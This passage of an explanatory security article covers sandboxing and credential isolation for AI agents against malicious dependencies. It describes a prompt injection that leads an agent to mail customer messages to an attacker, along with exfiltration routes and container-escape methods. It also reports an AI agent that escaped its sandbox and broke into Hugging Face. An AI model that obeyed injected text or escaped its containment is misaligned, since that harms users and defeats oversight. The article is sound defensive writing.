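| Customers' messages and saved attachments | Stolen | Safe outside the page reader |
| Pages that the parser reads | Stolen | The parser can read them, but can't contact the attacker's server |
| A program that stays on the machine | Possible under the agent's account | Removed with the container |
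| Control over the text that the model receives | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the main remaining danger for the second company. The parser can add a prompt injection to a page before returning it. If the agent can send mail without approval, the injection could make it send a customer's message to the attacker. The company doesn't have to replace its keys, but it has to rebuild the page reader and check what the agent did after reading affected pages.

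The second company would lose more if the malicious package were http-lib, because model-client uses it too. The malicious code would run in the agent loop, where it could read customers' messages as the agent sent them to the model. It still couldn't read the real keys, but it could make requests through the broker. Isolation is most effective for packages that only one tool needs, and a package shared by several parts of the agent has to be safe in all of them.

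### Isolation in deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for only 9 of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Seven of the 13 business agents had other configurable safeguards but no documented sandboxing. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so some of the other 21 agents may have had isolation that nobody described.

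Users often don't turn on the isolation available to them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 people who used coding agents, of whom 26 currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university networks, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use in general may well be lower. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were difficult networking and having to set up their tools again, with 8 mentions each.

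The available products also isolate credentials incompletely. Prasakis compared five working microVM sandboxes, including Prasakis's own, SideKernel. SideKernel keeps the login for Claude Code in a proxy outside the virtual machine, but only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for a user's other secrets. An agent with a mailbox password and a ticket token would need that store or a separate broker.

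An agent's network checks, if it has any, may cover only one tool. Li and colleagues found that the built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three coding agents. A package's code doesn't go through the agent's fetching tool, so the restriction has to apply to the whole process or container.

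MCP servers can also expose files without any malware. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) screened 4,806 servers and flagged 787 (16.4 percent) that could access files although they weren't categorised as file tools. Many of these save data for legitimate reasons, so the flag alone doesn't indicate a flaw, but tests confirmed 150 vulnerable instances.

### Ways around isolation

Agents need broad access to be useful. A coding agent has to read and edit the project, so SideKernel gives it access to the current folder, and Prasakis accepts that the agent could destroy anything there. If triage-agent had to search the open web, a list of three permitted sites would make it useless. The developers could use one program to download pages and run the parser separately in a container with no network access, but the downloader would still need broad access to the web.

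Malware can also send stolen data out through a permitted service. The LiteLLM malware's fallback was to upload data to the victim's own GitHub account, which would work if the network list included GitHub and the malware could find or use a GitHub token. Malware could also include the attacker's own API key for the model provider and send data to the attacker's account there. A broker can prevent this by replacing the key in every request, whatever the agent supplied.

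Restrictions on build servers are at an early stage. GitHub is previewing a network firewall for its build service, but so far it only records outgoing connections. Those records can help a team discover a theft afterwards. GitHub plans to add blocking later.

Isolation software has flaws of its own. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses in container software. Prasakis gives the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

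Many container escapes don't require a new vulnerability, because developers give the container too much access. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found security-testing agents whose containers could use the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. Malicious code with that access can start another container with the host's whole file system attached. In triage-agent, mounting the socket in the page reader would give html-parser access to the broker's keys again.
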